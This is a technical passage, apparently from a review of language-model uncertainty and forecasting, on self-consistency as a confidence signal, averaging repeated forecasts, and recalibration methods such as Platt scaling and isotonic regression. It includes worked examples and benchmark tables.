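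Ding also compared agreement with stated confidence, using GPT-4.1 mini on 50 GPQA questions. The rank correlation with correctness was 0.31 for agreement and 0.21 for stated confidence, with wide and overlapping margins of error. The ECE was 0.30 for agreement and 0.32 for stated confidence. On this evidence, replacing stated confidence with agreement changes little.

Althoubi's results are more favourable. For two Qwen3 models, the AUROC of agreement, averaged over question sets, was between 0.80 and 0.96. Multiple-choice questions limit the AUROC because a lucky guess is marked correct, just like an answer the model knew. Gemma-3-12B had an AUROC of 0.605 on GPQA, but it answered only 39% of the questions correctly, and Althoubi calculates that more than half of those correct answers were guesses. This would limit any signal taken from the model's own output to an AUROC of 0.735. The same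 formula gives a limit of 0.79 for a model that is right on 70% of two-option questions.

Agreement is more dependable as a way to save computation. In a simulation on Ding's data, a rule that stopped sampling once a consensus appeared used 60% fewer samples without making more errors. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (Sethi, 2026) stresses that ranking answers, withholding doubtful ones and correcting them are separate uses of an agreement score. Success at one does not imply success at another.

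### Why wrong answers coincide

The worst case is when a model repeats the same incorrect response across many samples, which *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls a self-consistent error. Such errors stayed as common or became more common as models grew. Methods that rely on disagreement between samples cannot detect them. One such method, semantic entropy, groups answers by meaning before measuring their spread. According to Althoubi's account of the results, it had an AUROC of 0.88 on errors that varied between samples but 0.46 on self-consistent errors, slightly worse than guessing.

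The model's preference for a particular wrong answer is enough to explain most of this agreement. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) reanalysed Ding's data, in which several participants had often sampled answers to the same question. For each batch of 50 answers with a wrong majority, they used the other batches for the same question to estimate how often the model answered correctly and which wrong answers it preferred. They then simulated independent answers with those frequencies and measured the agreement in simulated batches that also had a wrong majority.

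The simulation reproduced 81–93% of the observed agreement on GPQA and 59–78% on AIME. For five open models sampled with one fixed prompt, it reproduced nearly all of the agreement. Differences between the participants' prompts could explain the remaining agreement in the GPT-4.1 data, but the study cannot separate the effect of the model from the effect of the sampling procedure. It is also unknown why models give certain wrong answers more often than others.

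If a model consistently favours one answer to each question, more runs identify that answer more reliably but don't make it more likely to be right. Suppose a model answers a two-option question correctly in 40% of runs. The majority answer from 64 runs will be right only about 5% of the time. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) found that accuracy fell in this way on 57% and 66% of GPQA questions for two small, older models. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34% to 37% and from 27% to 31%, because it rose a lot on a few questions. For the weaker model, Llama-3-8B, the answers with the highest agreement were right only 29% of the time, less often than those with low agreement.

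A model sometimes repeats an answer because of its position rather than its content. When Ding shuffled the order of the options on 48 GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 mini kept the same majority answer, by content, on only 35% of them, and GPT-4.1 on 56%. Both models chose option D too rarely, regardless of its content.

### The effect of reasoning

Ding did not test models trained to reason at length, which now dominate. Such models are hard to compare with ordinary ones because the two usually also differ in size and training data. Althoubi avoided this problem by using Qwen3, an open model whose users can switch reasoning on or off without changing its weights, the numbers learned in training. He sampled two sizes of Qwen3 eight times per question on five question sets, along with four other models, for 74,944 samples in total.

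The experiment measured how often wrong answers coincide. For a question with n wrong answers, of which nₐ give the particular answer a, the collision index is

C = Σₐ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

The index is the chance that two wrong answers, picked at random without replacement, are the same. If four of six wrong runs give 12, one gives 15 and one gives 20, the index is (4 × 3)/(6 × 5), or 0.40. The table shows the average index for questions with at least two wrong answers.

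| Question set | 8B model, reasoning on | 8B model, reasoning off | 32B model, reasoning on | 32B model, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (open answers) | 0.509 | 0.379 | 0.487 | 0.297 |
| AIME (open answers) | 0.263 | 0.141 | 0.193 | 0.096 |
| AMC (open answers) | 0.253 | 0.218 | 0.594 | 0.163 |
| GPQA Diamond (four options) | 0.771 | 0.650 | 0.744 | 0.609 |
| MMLU-Pro (ten options) | 0.748 | 0.601 | 0.771 | 0.590 |

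In all ten comparisons, wrong answers matched each other more often when reasoning was on. Reasoning also made the models more accurate, so the questions they still got wrong were probably harder, which alone might have raised the index. Althoubi therefore repeated the analysis on questions that the same model got wrong at least twice in both modes. One comparison had too few such questions, and the other nine gave the same result.

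Concentrated errors nevertheless did little net harm to majority voting. They matter mainly on questions where fewer than half of a model's runs are right, and reasoning roughly offset the harm by reducing the share of such questions from 37% to 14% on average. On MATH-500, a vote among eight runs made about 25% fewer errors than a single run, both in models that reasoned and in models that did not. On questions where most runs were wrong, the vote produced the right answer less often in reasoning models (9.8% against 14.4%), but this difference could be due to chance.

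Giving more weight to runs with higher confidence did not help. Althoubi tried seven ways of weighting votes on eight models and five question sets, and none of the 280 combinations was significantly better than a plain majority vote.

### Averaging repeated forecasts

For future events, repetition is more useful when each run states a probability and the analyst averages the numbers. The benefit follows from an identity. For a question with outcome o and forecasts p₁ to pₖ, whose average is p̄,

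average of (pᵢ − o)² = (p̄ − o)² + variance of the pᵢ

Averaging the forecasts from repeated runs gives a Brier score at least as good as the average score of the individual runs, and the gain equals the variance between runs. Alur and colleagues illustrate this with a forecaster that forecasts 100% half the time and 0% the other half. Whatever the outcome, its expected Brier score is 0.5, while a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25.

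On ForecastBench questions, a single run of the AIA Forecaster had a Brier score of 0.1182. Averaging the forecasts from ten runs lowered the score to 0.1140, and taking their median did equally well, at 0.1138. The gain of 0.0042 from averaging means that single runs typically differed from the average forecast by six or seven percentage points. The exact size of the gain is uncertain because another comparison on the same questions gave a single-run score of 0.1199, probably because it used different runs.

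The first few runs provide most of the benefit of averaging. If runs vary independently around a common average, the mean of k runs removes a fraction 1 − 1/k of the loss from that variation: 80% with five runs, 90% with ten and 93% with fifteen. Averaging does not remove error that all the runs share. The AIA results show similar diminishing returns on 1,610 prediction-market questions, where the Brier score fell sharply between one and five forecasts and only a little more by fifteen.

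Asking the model to judge its own forecasts worked less well than averaging them. A copy of the model that read all ten forecasts and picked the best scored 0.1191, and one that combined them without a prescribed method scored 0.1168.

Dai and colleagues found that averaging repeated forecasts helped weaker models more. Averaging ten forecasts improved the Brier score from 0.185 to 0.169 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.158 to 0.143 for Qwen3-32B. Averaging three improved Claude Sonnet 4's score from 0.146 to 0.143. Averaging also improved discrimination, raising the AUROC of Qwen3-32B from 0.661 to 0.700. A recalibration map that preserves the order of forecasts cannot improve discrimination. Calibration improved less, with ECE falling from 0.111 to 0.097 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.104 to 0.100 for Claude Sonnet 4.

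### Stability and error

Repeated forecasts can be very stable and still be wrong. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) examines forecasts of whether late-stage cancer trials would reach completion. For every model tested, the typical standard deviation between runs was about two percentage points. Yet all the models were too pessimistic. The trials reached completion 75.4% of the time, while the average forecast was 65.8% for Claude and 71.4% for GPT-5.5. Claude's average forecast was 9.6 percentage points too low, almost five times its typical standard deviation between runs, and comparing those runs could not have revealed the error.

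DeepSeek's typical variation was equally small, but the model answered exactly 0 or 100 for 85% of the trials. Over six runs, 43% of its forecasts never changed, while 21% switched between 0 and 100. Its Brier score was 0.223, worse than the 0.193 from always forecasting the base rate.

Repeated answers can also agree closely without being very accurate when a model predicts opinions instead of events. In the survey experiment in *CFOs Meet LLMs*, Graham, Harvey and Jha (2026) had GPT-5.4 play the chief financial officers of particular companies and rate their optimism about the American economy from 0 to 100. They repeated each of 6,075 prompts three times. Answers to the same prompt had an average standard deviation of 2.2 points, and differences between prompts made up about 96% of the total variance. But the model's ratings explained only about 27% of the variance in the real officers'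 ratings.

Spread among repeated forecasts might still be a useful warning if forecasts that vary more are less accurate. Dai and colleagues tested this by ranking questions by the variance of their repeated forecasts and plotting the Brier score along the ranking. Variance tracked error better than the model's stated confidence did, but among the questions with the most variance it no longer distinguished larger errors from smaller ones. A calibrator that the team had trained on outcomes and human forecasts gave a more reliable warning.

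Spread and error may be related partly because both depend on how close a forecast is to 0% or 100%. Forecasts near those extremes have little room to vary, and if they are calibrated they also have low Brier scores. Forecasts near 50% can vary more and have higher scores even when they are calibrated. A low spread also doesn't guarantee a small error. For a fair coin, every run can state exactly 50%, and the Brier score is still 0.25. To find out whether spread adds information beyond the forecast itself, researchers would have to compare questions with the same average forecast but different spreads.

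## How do resolved questions correct a stated probability?

Claude's forecasts for the cancer trials were almost ten points too low on average, so an analyst could raise its forecasts for future trials of the same kind. Recalibration makes such corrections systematic. The analyst fits a recalibration map to resolved questions and uses it to convert a stated probability p into a corrected probability q. The map treats p only as a score, so it works as long as the model's stated probabilities relate to outcomes in the same way on new questions.

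### Building a record of forecasts

The analyst records each forecast before anyone knows the outcome. As questions resolve, the analyst pairs each forecast with its outcome (1 or 0), uses the pairs to fit a function that converts stated probabilities into corrected ones, and applies it to forecasts on questions that are still open. The model itself doesn't change, so the method also works for models that outsiders can use only through a company's interface.

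Recording forecasts before the questions resolve guards against the model having learned the outcomes in training. Suppose some outcomes were in its training data, and 98% of the events it gave a 90% probability happened. A calibration map fitted to this record would turn 90% into 98%, which is too high for events whose outcomes were not in the training data.

The timing of outcomes can also bias the record. A question such as "Will the two companies merge by December?" can resolve "yes" in March, but it usually resolves "no" only at the end of the year. If an analyst fits a correction in June to the questions resolved so far, the data will contain too many "yes" outcomes. The analyst can avoid this by waiting until every question in a batch has passed its deadline.

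Tests on past data should follow the same order of events. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) recalibrates forecasts from a source other than the language model. It fits the map for each question only to questions that had already resolved, and it leaves the forecasts unchanged until 150 outcomes are available.

An analyst needs to test a map on forecasts that weren't used to fit it. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, a study of image and text classifiers, assume that the fitting and test data come from the same distribution. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) randomly split its cases in half and corrected each half with a map fitted to the other. Testing on one forecast at a time, with the map fitted to the rest, is a weaker check if the record contains several forecasts of the same question.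 *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) used this check and warns that its results may be optimistic, because forecasts of the same question from other dates could remain in the fitting data.

### Histogram binning

The simplest map is histogram binning. The analyst sorts the recorded forecasts into bins, as for a reliability diagram, and replaces every forecast in a bin with the share of the bin's events that happened:

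q = (events in the bin that happened) / (forecasts in the bin)

Foster and Hart's procedure is histogram binning with a separate bin for every number the forecaster uses.

Suppose a model gives ten events probabilities of 10%, 20%, 30%, 40%, 55%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 95%, and the events at 30%, 60%, 80%, 90% and 95% happen. If the analyst uses two bins divided at 50%, one of the four events in the lower bin happens and four of the six in the upper bin do, so the map changes every forecast below 50% to 25% and every forecast above 50% to 67%. This worsens the Brier score from 0.1705 to 0.2083, because 55% and 95% now get the same value.

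More bins would preserve more of the differences between forecasts but leave fewer outcomes in each bin. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) sets a minimum of ten items per bin. If a bin has ten events, each with a 70% chance, the measured frequency still has a standard error of about 14 percentage points.

### Temperature scaling and Platt scaling

Fitting a formula with one or two parameters uses all the outcomes at once. The common formulas adjust the log-odds of the stated probability p, log(p/(1 − p)), which are zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below it. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns log-odds back into a probability.

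Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a fitted number T:

q = σ(log(p/(1 − p)) / T)

A T above 1 moves forecasts towards 50%, and a T below 1 moves them away from it. This T is separate from the temperature setting that controls how random a model's output is.

No value of T can move a forecast from one side of 50% to the other. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) tested the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The model stated high confidence but was right only 22.4% of the time. Even an extremely large T lowers such confidence only to 50%, which is still 27.6 points too high. The best T gave an ECE of 0.283, just above the limit of 0.276.

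Platt scaling removes the limit by adding an offset. John Platt proposed it in 1999 for support vector machines, classifiers whose raw scores are not probabilities. The version for stated probabilities has a slope a and an offset b:

q = σ(a × log(p/(1 − p)) + b)

Temperature scaling is the special case with a = 1/T and b = 0. The formula is easier to picture in terms of odds, since it raises the stated odds to the power a and multiplies the result by eᵇ:

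q/(1 − q) = eᵇ × (p/(1 − p))ᵃ

With a slope of 1.73 and no offset, the correction raises the forecast's odds to the power 1.73. A forecast of 80% has odds of 4 to 1, which become about 11 to 1, or about 92%. A forecast of 60% has odds of 1.5 to 1, which become about 2 to 1, or 67%. The table compares this map with two others.

| Stated probability | Slope 1.73, offset 0 | Slope 0.6, offset 0 | Slope 1, offset −0.5 |
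|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8% | 30% | 13% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 38% |
| 60% | 67% | 56% | 48% |
| 80% | 92% | 70% | 71% |
| 95% | 99% | 85% | 92% |

A slope above 1 corrects forecasts too close to 50%, and a slope below 1 corrects forecasts too extreme. A negative offset lowers every forecast, which suits a model whose probabilities for "yes" are generally too high.

To fit the map, the analyst chooses the a and b that minimise the log loss on the record. The log loss is a proper scoring rule that equals −log q for an event that happened and −log(1 − q) for one that didn't. For the ten forecasts above, the fit gives a slope of 1.12 and an offset of −0.33. The map lowers 80% to 77% and leaves 95% almost unchanged. The corrected forecasts average 50%, the base rate of the ten events, while the stated ones averaged 55%.

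Log-odds are infinite at 0% and 100%, so analysts first move those forecasts slightly towards 50%. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* sets the limits at 0.000001 and 0.999999. The choice of limits matters for a model that often forecasts 0% or 100%, as DeepSeek did for the cancer trials. The log-odds are 13.8 at the upper limit but only 4.6 at 99%, so a single wrong forecast of 100% can greatly affect the fitted slope.

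When few outcomes are available, analysts often add a penalty to keep a and b from fitting noise. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* penalises distance from a slope of 1 and an offset of 0, so the stated probabilities barely change when the evidence is weak. A penalty that pulled the slope towards 0 would pull all the forecasts towards a single value.

Some papers apply Platt scaling to the probability itself, with q = σ(Ap + B). Dai and colleagues used this version, and *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) gives it as the definition. This version alters forecasts that are already good, because no choice of A and B leaves them all unchanged. The closest match around 50%, with A = 4 and B = −2, turns 90% into 83%. The log-odds version leaves every forecast unchanged when a = 1 and b = 0.

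An analyst with few outcomes can fix the slope at 1 and take the offset from a known base rate. *Are Calibrated Decision Models Calibrated on Markets?* (2026) does this for weekly forecasts about the Nasdaq-100 share index. It takes each forecast's log-odds, subtracts the average log-odds of the model's forecasts so far, and adds the log-odds of the historical base rate, which comes mostly from 35 years of index data. If the forecasts have average log-odds of 1.0 (73%) and the base rate is 60%, the correction turns 80% into 69%. The paper applies this shift after four forecasts, but uses its Platt and isotonic maps for the same model only after 26 outcomes. The shift does not correct forecasts that are too extreme or too cautious.

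### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression uses no fixed formula. It assumes only that events with higher stated probabilities are at least as likely to happen as events with lower ones. Among all functions f that never decrease, it finds the one with the smallest squared error on the record:

minimise Σ (f(pᵢ) − oᵢ)²

The solution is a step function. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) describes the method as binning in which the data determine the bin edges.

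Analysts usually compute the solution with the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm. It sorts the outcomes from lowest forecast to highest and treats each one as a block. Whenever a block has a higher average than the next block, the algorithm merges the two and averages all their outcomes. It repeats this until the averages never decrease.

From the lowest forecast to the highest, the ten outcomes are 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1. The zeros at 10% and 20% don't need to merge. The 1 at 30% comes before the 0 at 40%, so the two merge into a block with an average of 1/2. The 0 at 55% is below 1/2, so it joins the block and lowers the average to 1/3. The 1 at 60% and the 0 at 70% form another block, with an average of 1/2. The last three outcomes are all 1, and nothing more needs to merge.

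| Stated probability | Outcome | Two bins | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 25% | 6% | 0% |
| 20% | 0 | 25% | 13% | 0% |
| 30% | 1 | 25% | 22% | 33% |
| 40% | 0 | 25% | 31% | 33% |
| 55% | 0 | 67% | 47% | 33% |
| 60% | 1 | 67% | 53% | 50% |
| 70% | 0 | 67% | 65% | 50% |
| 80% | 1 | 67% | 77% | 100% |
| 90% | 1 | 67% | 90% | 100% |
| 95% | 1 | 67% | 95% | 100% |
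| **Brier score: 0.1705** | | **0.2083** | **0.1664** | **0.1167** |

Isotonic regression has produced forecasts of 100% from only three events, which had stated probabilities of 80%, 90% and 95% and all happened. If those probabilities were exactly right and the events were independent, all three would happen 68% of the time, so the outcomes are no reason to treat such events as certain. *Are Calibrated Decision Models Calibrated on Markets?* limits isotonic regression's output to between 1% and 99% for one of its models, which at least avoids an infinite log loss.

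The Brier score of 0.1167 makes the map look more accurate than it is, because it is calculated on the same ten outcomes used to fit the steps. For a fairer test, the analyst can leave out one forecast, fit the map to the other nine, and correct the omitted forecast by linear interpolation between the fitted points. Repeating this for each of the ten gives a Brier score of 0.315, far worse than the original forecasts and worse than always stating 50%. Ten outcomes are far too few for isotonic regression, but the analyst can't see this from the score on the fitting data.

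Isotonic regression always appears perfectly calibrated on the data it was fitted to, because each block's value is the average of its outcomes. Rossellini, Barber and colleagues (2026), in *An analysis of binary isotonic regression*, proved that the calibration also carries over to new forecasts if there are enough outcomes and the old and new questions are independent draws from the same population. Their proof makes no assumption about how the stated probabilities relate to the true chances. It relies on a limit on the number of different values the map can produce. By their formula, ten outcomes can give at most five values, 100 outcomes at most 20, and 1,000 outcomes at most 89, which means many outcomes must share a value.

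The guaranteed bound on the ECE shrinks slowly, in proportion to n^(−1/6) apart from a logarithmic factor, where n is the number of outcomes. Halving the bound therefore takes about 64 times as many outcomes. Rossellini and colleagues think the bound is too pessimistic. If the true relation is increasing, they expect a rate of n^(−1/3), at which halving would take eight times as many.

Platt scaling has no comparable guarantee. It gives each stated probability its own corrected value by fitting a straight line on the log-odds scale, so if the true relation isn't a straight line, more data will not remove the error. For example, the small forecasting model EF-8B was nearly calibrated below 50%, but its forecasts above 50% were much too high. A Platt map that corrected its forecasts of 75% and 93% would also lower 30% to 16%. Isotonic regression could lower the high forecasts and leave the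 low ones alone.

### Extremizing combined forecasts

Forecasters discovered a close relative of Platt scaling while combining the opinions of several people. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, averaged people's probabilities and then applied the formula

q = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

When a is above 1, the formula moves the average away from 50%, which forecasters call extremizing. Dividing q by 1 − q gives (p/(1 − p))ᵃ, so the formula multiplies the log-odds by a. This is Platt scaling with a slope of a and no offset. Baron and colleagues also mention a version that multiplies the odds by a constant δ, which adds an offset of log δ to the log-odds.

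The main reason to extremize is that each forecaster has only part of the evidence. In *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, Neyman and Roughgarden (2021) give the example of a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. Two people each see a different toss, and both tosses land heads. Each person should put the chance of heads at 2/3, but someone who had seen both tosses would say 3/4. The average of the two forecasts is still 2/3, which is too cautious given the combined evidence.

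Baron and colleagues give random error near the ends of the scale as another reason averaged forecasts are too cautious. If the best forecast is 99%, a forecaster can be at most one point too high but many points too low, so the average tends to be too low. The median largely avoids this effect, but it can still be too cautious because forecasters are missing evidence.

In their model, forecasters who know they lack evidence multiply their log-odds by some number c below 1, and the right correction for the median is a = 1/c. For the superforecasters' medians, the best slope was 1.72, which implies a c of about 0.58. But extremizing is not always right. Baron and colleagues also found cases where the best slope was below 1, presumably because the original forecasts were much too extreme.

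An alternative is to average the log-odds of n forecasts instead of their probabilities, and then multiply the average by a factor d:

log(q/(1 − q)) = (d/n) Σ log(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ))

This is also Platt scaling, applied to a particular kind of average. The average of the log-odds is the logarithm of the geometric mean of the odds:

G = (Π pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ))^(1/n)

Odds of G correspond to the probability g = G/(1 + G), whose log-odds are log G. The formula therefore becomes

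log(q/(1 − q)) = d × log(g/(1 − g))

which is Platt scaling of g with a slope of d and no offset.

The appendix to the AIA Forecaster report derives the same result, but Alur and colleagues inaccurately describe the method as Platt scaling of the "geometric mean of forecasts". That phrase means (Π pᵢ)^(1/n), whereas the derivation uses the geometric mean of the odds. For forecasts of 90% and 50%, the geometric mean of the probabilities is 67%. The odds are 9 and 1, and their geometric mean is 3, so g is 75%. Platt scaling with a slope of √3 changes 67% to 77% and 75% to 87%.

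The last line of their derivation is correct because it uses the geometric means of both pᵢ and 1 − pᵢ, whose ratio is G. Some intermediate lines also place the exponent outside the logarithm when it belongs inside. These slips in the explanation do not affect the formula for averaging log-odds. The AIA Forecaster uses neither kind of geometric mean for its final forecast, since its supervisor produces a single probability, which Platt scaling then adjusts.

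The slope of √3 has less theoretical support than its source suggests. Alur and colleagues took it from Neyman and Roughgarden, who studied forecasts of quantities such as economic growth. In their setting, the person combining the forecasts knows the prior m, the value to expect before seeing any expert's evidence. Their rule moves the average forecast x̄ away from m on an ordinary scale, without log-odds:

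x = m + d(x̄ − m)

The d that gives the best guarantee in their proof is 1.29 for two experts and 1.62 for ten, and it approaches √3 only as the number of experts grows very large. The AIA Forecaster normally combines ten runs.

When the prior is 50% and the average forecast is 60%, both methods give about 67% with a factor of √3. With other values, they can differ greatly. If the prior is 50% and the average is 90%, the rule gives 119%, which is not a valid probability. If the prior is 10% and the average is 20%, the rule raises the forecast to 27%, while multiplying the log-odds by √3 lowers it to 8%. The proof therefore does not justify using √3 as a slope for log-odds. The evidence for that slope is that it improved the AIA Forecaster's scores. Alur and colleagues chose a fixed value to avoid fitting the slope to their benchmark.

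An offset lets Platt scaling move forecasts away from a base rate instead of from 50%. With a slope of √3 and an offset of 1.61, a forecast of 10% stays at 10% and a forecast of 20% rises to 31%. Resolved questions can show whether such an offset is appropriate.

### What an increasing map cannot change

Platt scaling with a positive slope changes the probabilities but not their order, so AUROC stays the same. Using a separate map for each type of question can change the order, but only between questions of different types.

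The same limit applies when a system uses confidence to decide which questions to answer and which to pass to a person. Shen tested eleven small models on two sets of multiple-choice questions, collecting 25,168 answers. All 22 fitted Platt maps had positive slopes, so the sets of answers that a confidence threshold could select stayed the same. For example, if 300 answers had a stated confidence of at least 90% and the map turned 90% into 65%, the same 300 answers would pass a threshold of 65%. Users can learn from recalibration what error rate to expect at each threshold, but they cannot use it to select a better set of answers.

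Platt scaling can therefore greatly improve the calibration of a model whose confidence contains almost no information. Qwen2.5-0.5B answered 33.7% of one set of science questions correctly, and its confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.522. Platt scaling reduced its ECE from 0.497 to 0.022. It can do this by giving nearly every answer a probability close to the model's average accuracy, much as the base-rate forecaster does for events.

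Isotonic regression never reverses the order of two forecasts, but it can make them equal. In Shen's tests, it reduced the average number of distinct confidence levels from 20.2 to 5.3, and in the worst cases it left only one. When all answers have the same confidence, a threshold can only accept them all or reject them all.

Such ties can change AUROC slightly, because AUROC counts a tied pair as half correct. AUROC rises from 0.84 to 0.90 on the ten forecasts above because the algorithm merges forecasts where the outcomes contradict their order. The gain also comes from measuring AUROC on the same data used for fitting. Dai and colleagues found almost no change on real forecasting questions that resolved later. The AUROC for Claude Sonnet 4 was 0.723 before recalibration, 0.723 after Platt scaling and 0.724 after isotonic regression.

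An increasing map can't correct a model's stated numbers if they mean different things on different questions. For example, a "90" from GPT-5.2 on the Kalshi questions apparently meant a 90% chance of the event when its answer was "yes" and a 10% chance when its answer was "no", but recalibration would assign both cases the same probability. If that reading is right, the analyst should subtract the number from 100 whenever the answer is "no" before fitting the map.

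## How much does recalibration help, and how many outcomes does it need?

Recalibration can remove at most a forecaster's calibration error, so it helps badly calibrated models a lot and well-calibrated ones hardly at all. In published tests on language models, it improved Brier scores by between almost nothing and about 0.10. An analyst also has to estimate the recalibration map from a limited number of outcomes, and the noise in that estimate cancels part of the gain.

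### The AIA Forecaster's comparison of corrections

Alur and colleagues compared several corrections on 498 ForecastBench questions: a fixed slope of √3, maps fitted to ForecastBench itself, and maps fitted to a benchmark that Danny Halawi and colleagues released in 2024. When they used ForecastBench for fitting, they corrected each forecast with a map fitted to all the others. Without correction, the average of ten runs had a Brier score of 0.1140.

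| Correction | Fixed slope of √3 | Fitted on the same benchmark | Fitted on another benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 0.1076 | 0.1071 | 0.1104 |
| Averaging log-odds, then multiplying | 0.1085 | – | – |
| Isotonic regression | – | 0.1097 | 0.1134 |
| Straight line (least squares) | – | 0.1119 | 0.1125 |

Platt scaling with the fixed slope improved the score by 0.0064, or about 6%, somewhat more than the 0.0042 gained by averaging ten runs instead of using one. But it is unclear which forecasts were scaled. The report gives 0.1076 both as the score for the plain average after scaling and as the main score for the full system, in which a supervisor model revises the forecast before scaling. The supervisor's forecasts scored 0.1125 before scaling, so Platt scaling may have improved the score by only 0.0049.

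The comparison has no error bars, but they can be estimated roughly. If the questions were independent, the gain from the fixed slope would have a standard error of about 0.004 if every forecast were 70%, and about 0.001 if every forecast were 90%. The overall gain is therefore probably real, but the difference between 0.1076 and 0.1071 is too small to distinguish from chance.

Isotonic regression gained less because it had to estimate more from the same outcomes. The AIA forecasts' main fault was being too close to 50%, which Platt scaling can correct with one parameter. Isotonic regression had to estimate the whole curve from 498 outcomes, and some of its steps will have fit chance patterns that don't carry over to other questions. When the team fitted the maps on the other benchmark, Platt scaling kept about half of its gain and isotonic regression kept about a seventh.

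The straight line did poorly for a different reason. A line steep enough to turn 70% into 81%, as the fixed slope does, would turn 95% into 120%. The fitted line has to be much flatter, so it corrects the middle forecasts too little.

Most of the improvement came from forecasts between 60% and 80%, followed by those between 20% and 40%, because the map moves these forecasts more than those near 50% or the extremes. With a slope of √3, it moves a forecast of about 77% by 12 points, one of 95% by only four points, and one of 50% not at all.

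### Results on later questions

Dai and colleagues found larger gains on questions from Metaculus and Polymarket. They fitted Platt scaling to 1,917 questions that resolved between April and July 2025, and tested it on 1,614 questions that resolved between August 2025 and January 2026. The last two models in the table had already been trained for forecasting.

| Model | Brier score as stated | Platt | Isotonic | ECE as stated | Platt | Isotonic |
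|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.146 | 0.129 | 0.129 | 0.104 | 0.034 | 0.038 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.157 | 0.139 | 0.138 | 0.119 | 0.051 | 0.043 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.158 | 0.142 | 0.137 | 0.111 | 0.079 | 0.040 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.185 | 0.151 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.094 | 0.054 |
| OpenForecaster-8B | 0.157 | 0.141 | 0.139 | 0.084 | 0.059 | 0.044 |
| Future-as-a-label-32B | 0.137 | 0.138 | 0.134 | 0.046 | 0.061 | 0.037 |

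Here isotonic regression did as well as Platt scaling or better. It probably had almost four times as many outcomes to fit as in the AIA test. The comparison also puts Platt scaling at a disadvantage, because the team applied it to the probability instead of the log-odds, and that version cannot leave good forecasts unchanged. This may be why it slightly worsened Future-as-a-label-32B, the best-calibrated of the six models. With thousands of outcomes and the log-odds version, the two methods can perform almost equally well. On 4,974 questions, *When Do Language Models Add Value?* reports Brier scores of 0.0756 for isotonic regression and 0.0757 for Platt scaling, both applied to forecasts from an outside source.

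### Forecasts on the wrong side of 50%

Alur and colleagues write that recalibration helps only when the original forecast is already on the correct side of 50%. This is true for a single forecast when the recalibration map pushes forecasts away from 50%. For example, such a map raises a 70% forecast to 81%, which worsens the score if the event doesn't happen.

An analyst applies the map to many forecasts, however, and some of them will always be on the wrong side. Suppose a share f of the events given probability p happens, and the map changes p to q. The average Brier score then changes by

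(q − f)² − (p − f)²

The correction helps whenever the corrected forecast q is closer than the original forecast p to f, the fraction of events that happen. Moving 70% to 81% improves the average score if more than about 76% of those events happen, so the correction can still help when almost a quarter of them don't.

The remark is wrong for other kinds of map. A slope below 1 helps the forecasts that were confident and wrong. With a slope of 0.6, a forecast of 90% becomes 79%, and the penalty if the event doesn't happen falls from 0.81 to 0.62.

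A map with an offset can also move a forecast across 50%. Platt scaling turns a forecast into 50% when the forecast's log-odds equal −b/a, where a is the slope and b is the offset. With a slope of 1 and an offset of −0.5, a forecast of 62% becomes 50%, and every forecast between 50% and 62% falls below 50%. Isotonic regression can also replace forecasts above 50% with a frequency below 50%.

Dai and colleagues' results show that this happens in practice. They measured accuracy as the share of forecasts on the right side of 50%, so a recalibration map can change it only by moving forecasts across 50%. Platt scaling raised accuracy from 79.9% to 82.7% for Claude Sonnet 4, a net gain of about 45 questions, and from 75.0% to 82.3% for Qwen3-8B, a net gain of about 118.

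These gains may be a poor measure of how well the models forecast individual questions, though. After Platt scaling, the four models without forecasting training all had an accuracy between 82.3% and 82.9%, although they differed in skill. One explanation is that most of the events did not happen and the scaling moved nearly every forecast below 50%.

### The October 2026 study of scientific evidence

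The largest gains from recalibration are in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, which tested predictions about biology. Each model read a hypothesis and up to 16 results from related experiments, then stated the probability that another experiment, whose result it couldn't see, supported the hypothesis.

The hypotheses came from three fields. Some concerned whether a drug raises or lowers a gene's activity in a cancer cell line, and others whether a cancer cell line depends on a particular gene. The rest concerned whether a genetic variant shifts a human trait in a stated direction. All the results were already in scientific databases, so the models were predicting hidden facts rather than future events.

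The team fitted Platt scaling separately in each field on half of the 2,000 test cases, then used it to correct the other half. The table shows averages over the three fields. Ibis0 is the team's name for the models it trained on outcomes.

| Model | Brier score before | Brier score after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, no reasoning | 0.3336 | 0.2315 | 0.661 | 0.658 |
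| Qwen3, reasoning | 0.2973 | 0.2148 | 0.704 | 0.703 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.2879 | 0.2055 | 0.737 | 0.736 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2772 | 0.1997 | 0.752 | 0.751 |
| Ibis0, no reasoning | 0.1933 | 0.1920 | 0.773 | 0.772 |
| Ibis0, reasoning | 0.2069 | 0.2062 | 0.733 | 0.733 |
| Ibis0, classifier | 0.1771 | 0.1706 | 0.820 | 0.819 |

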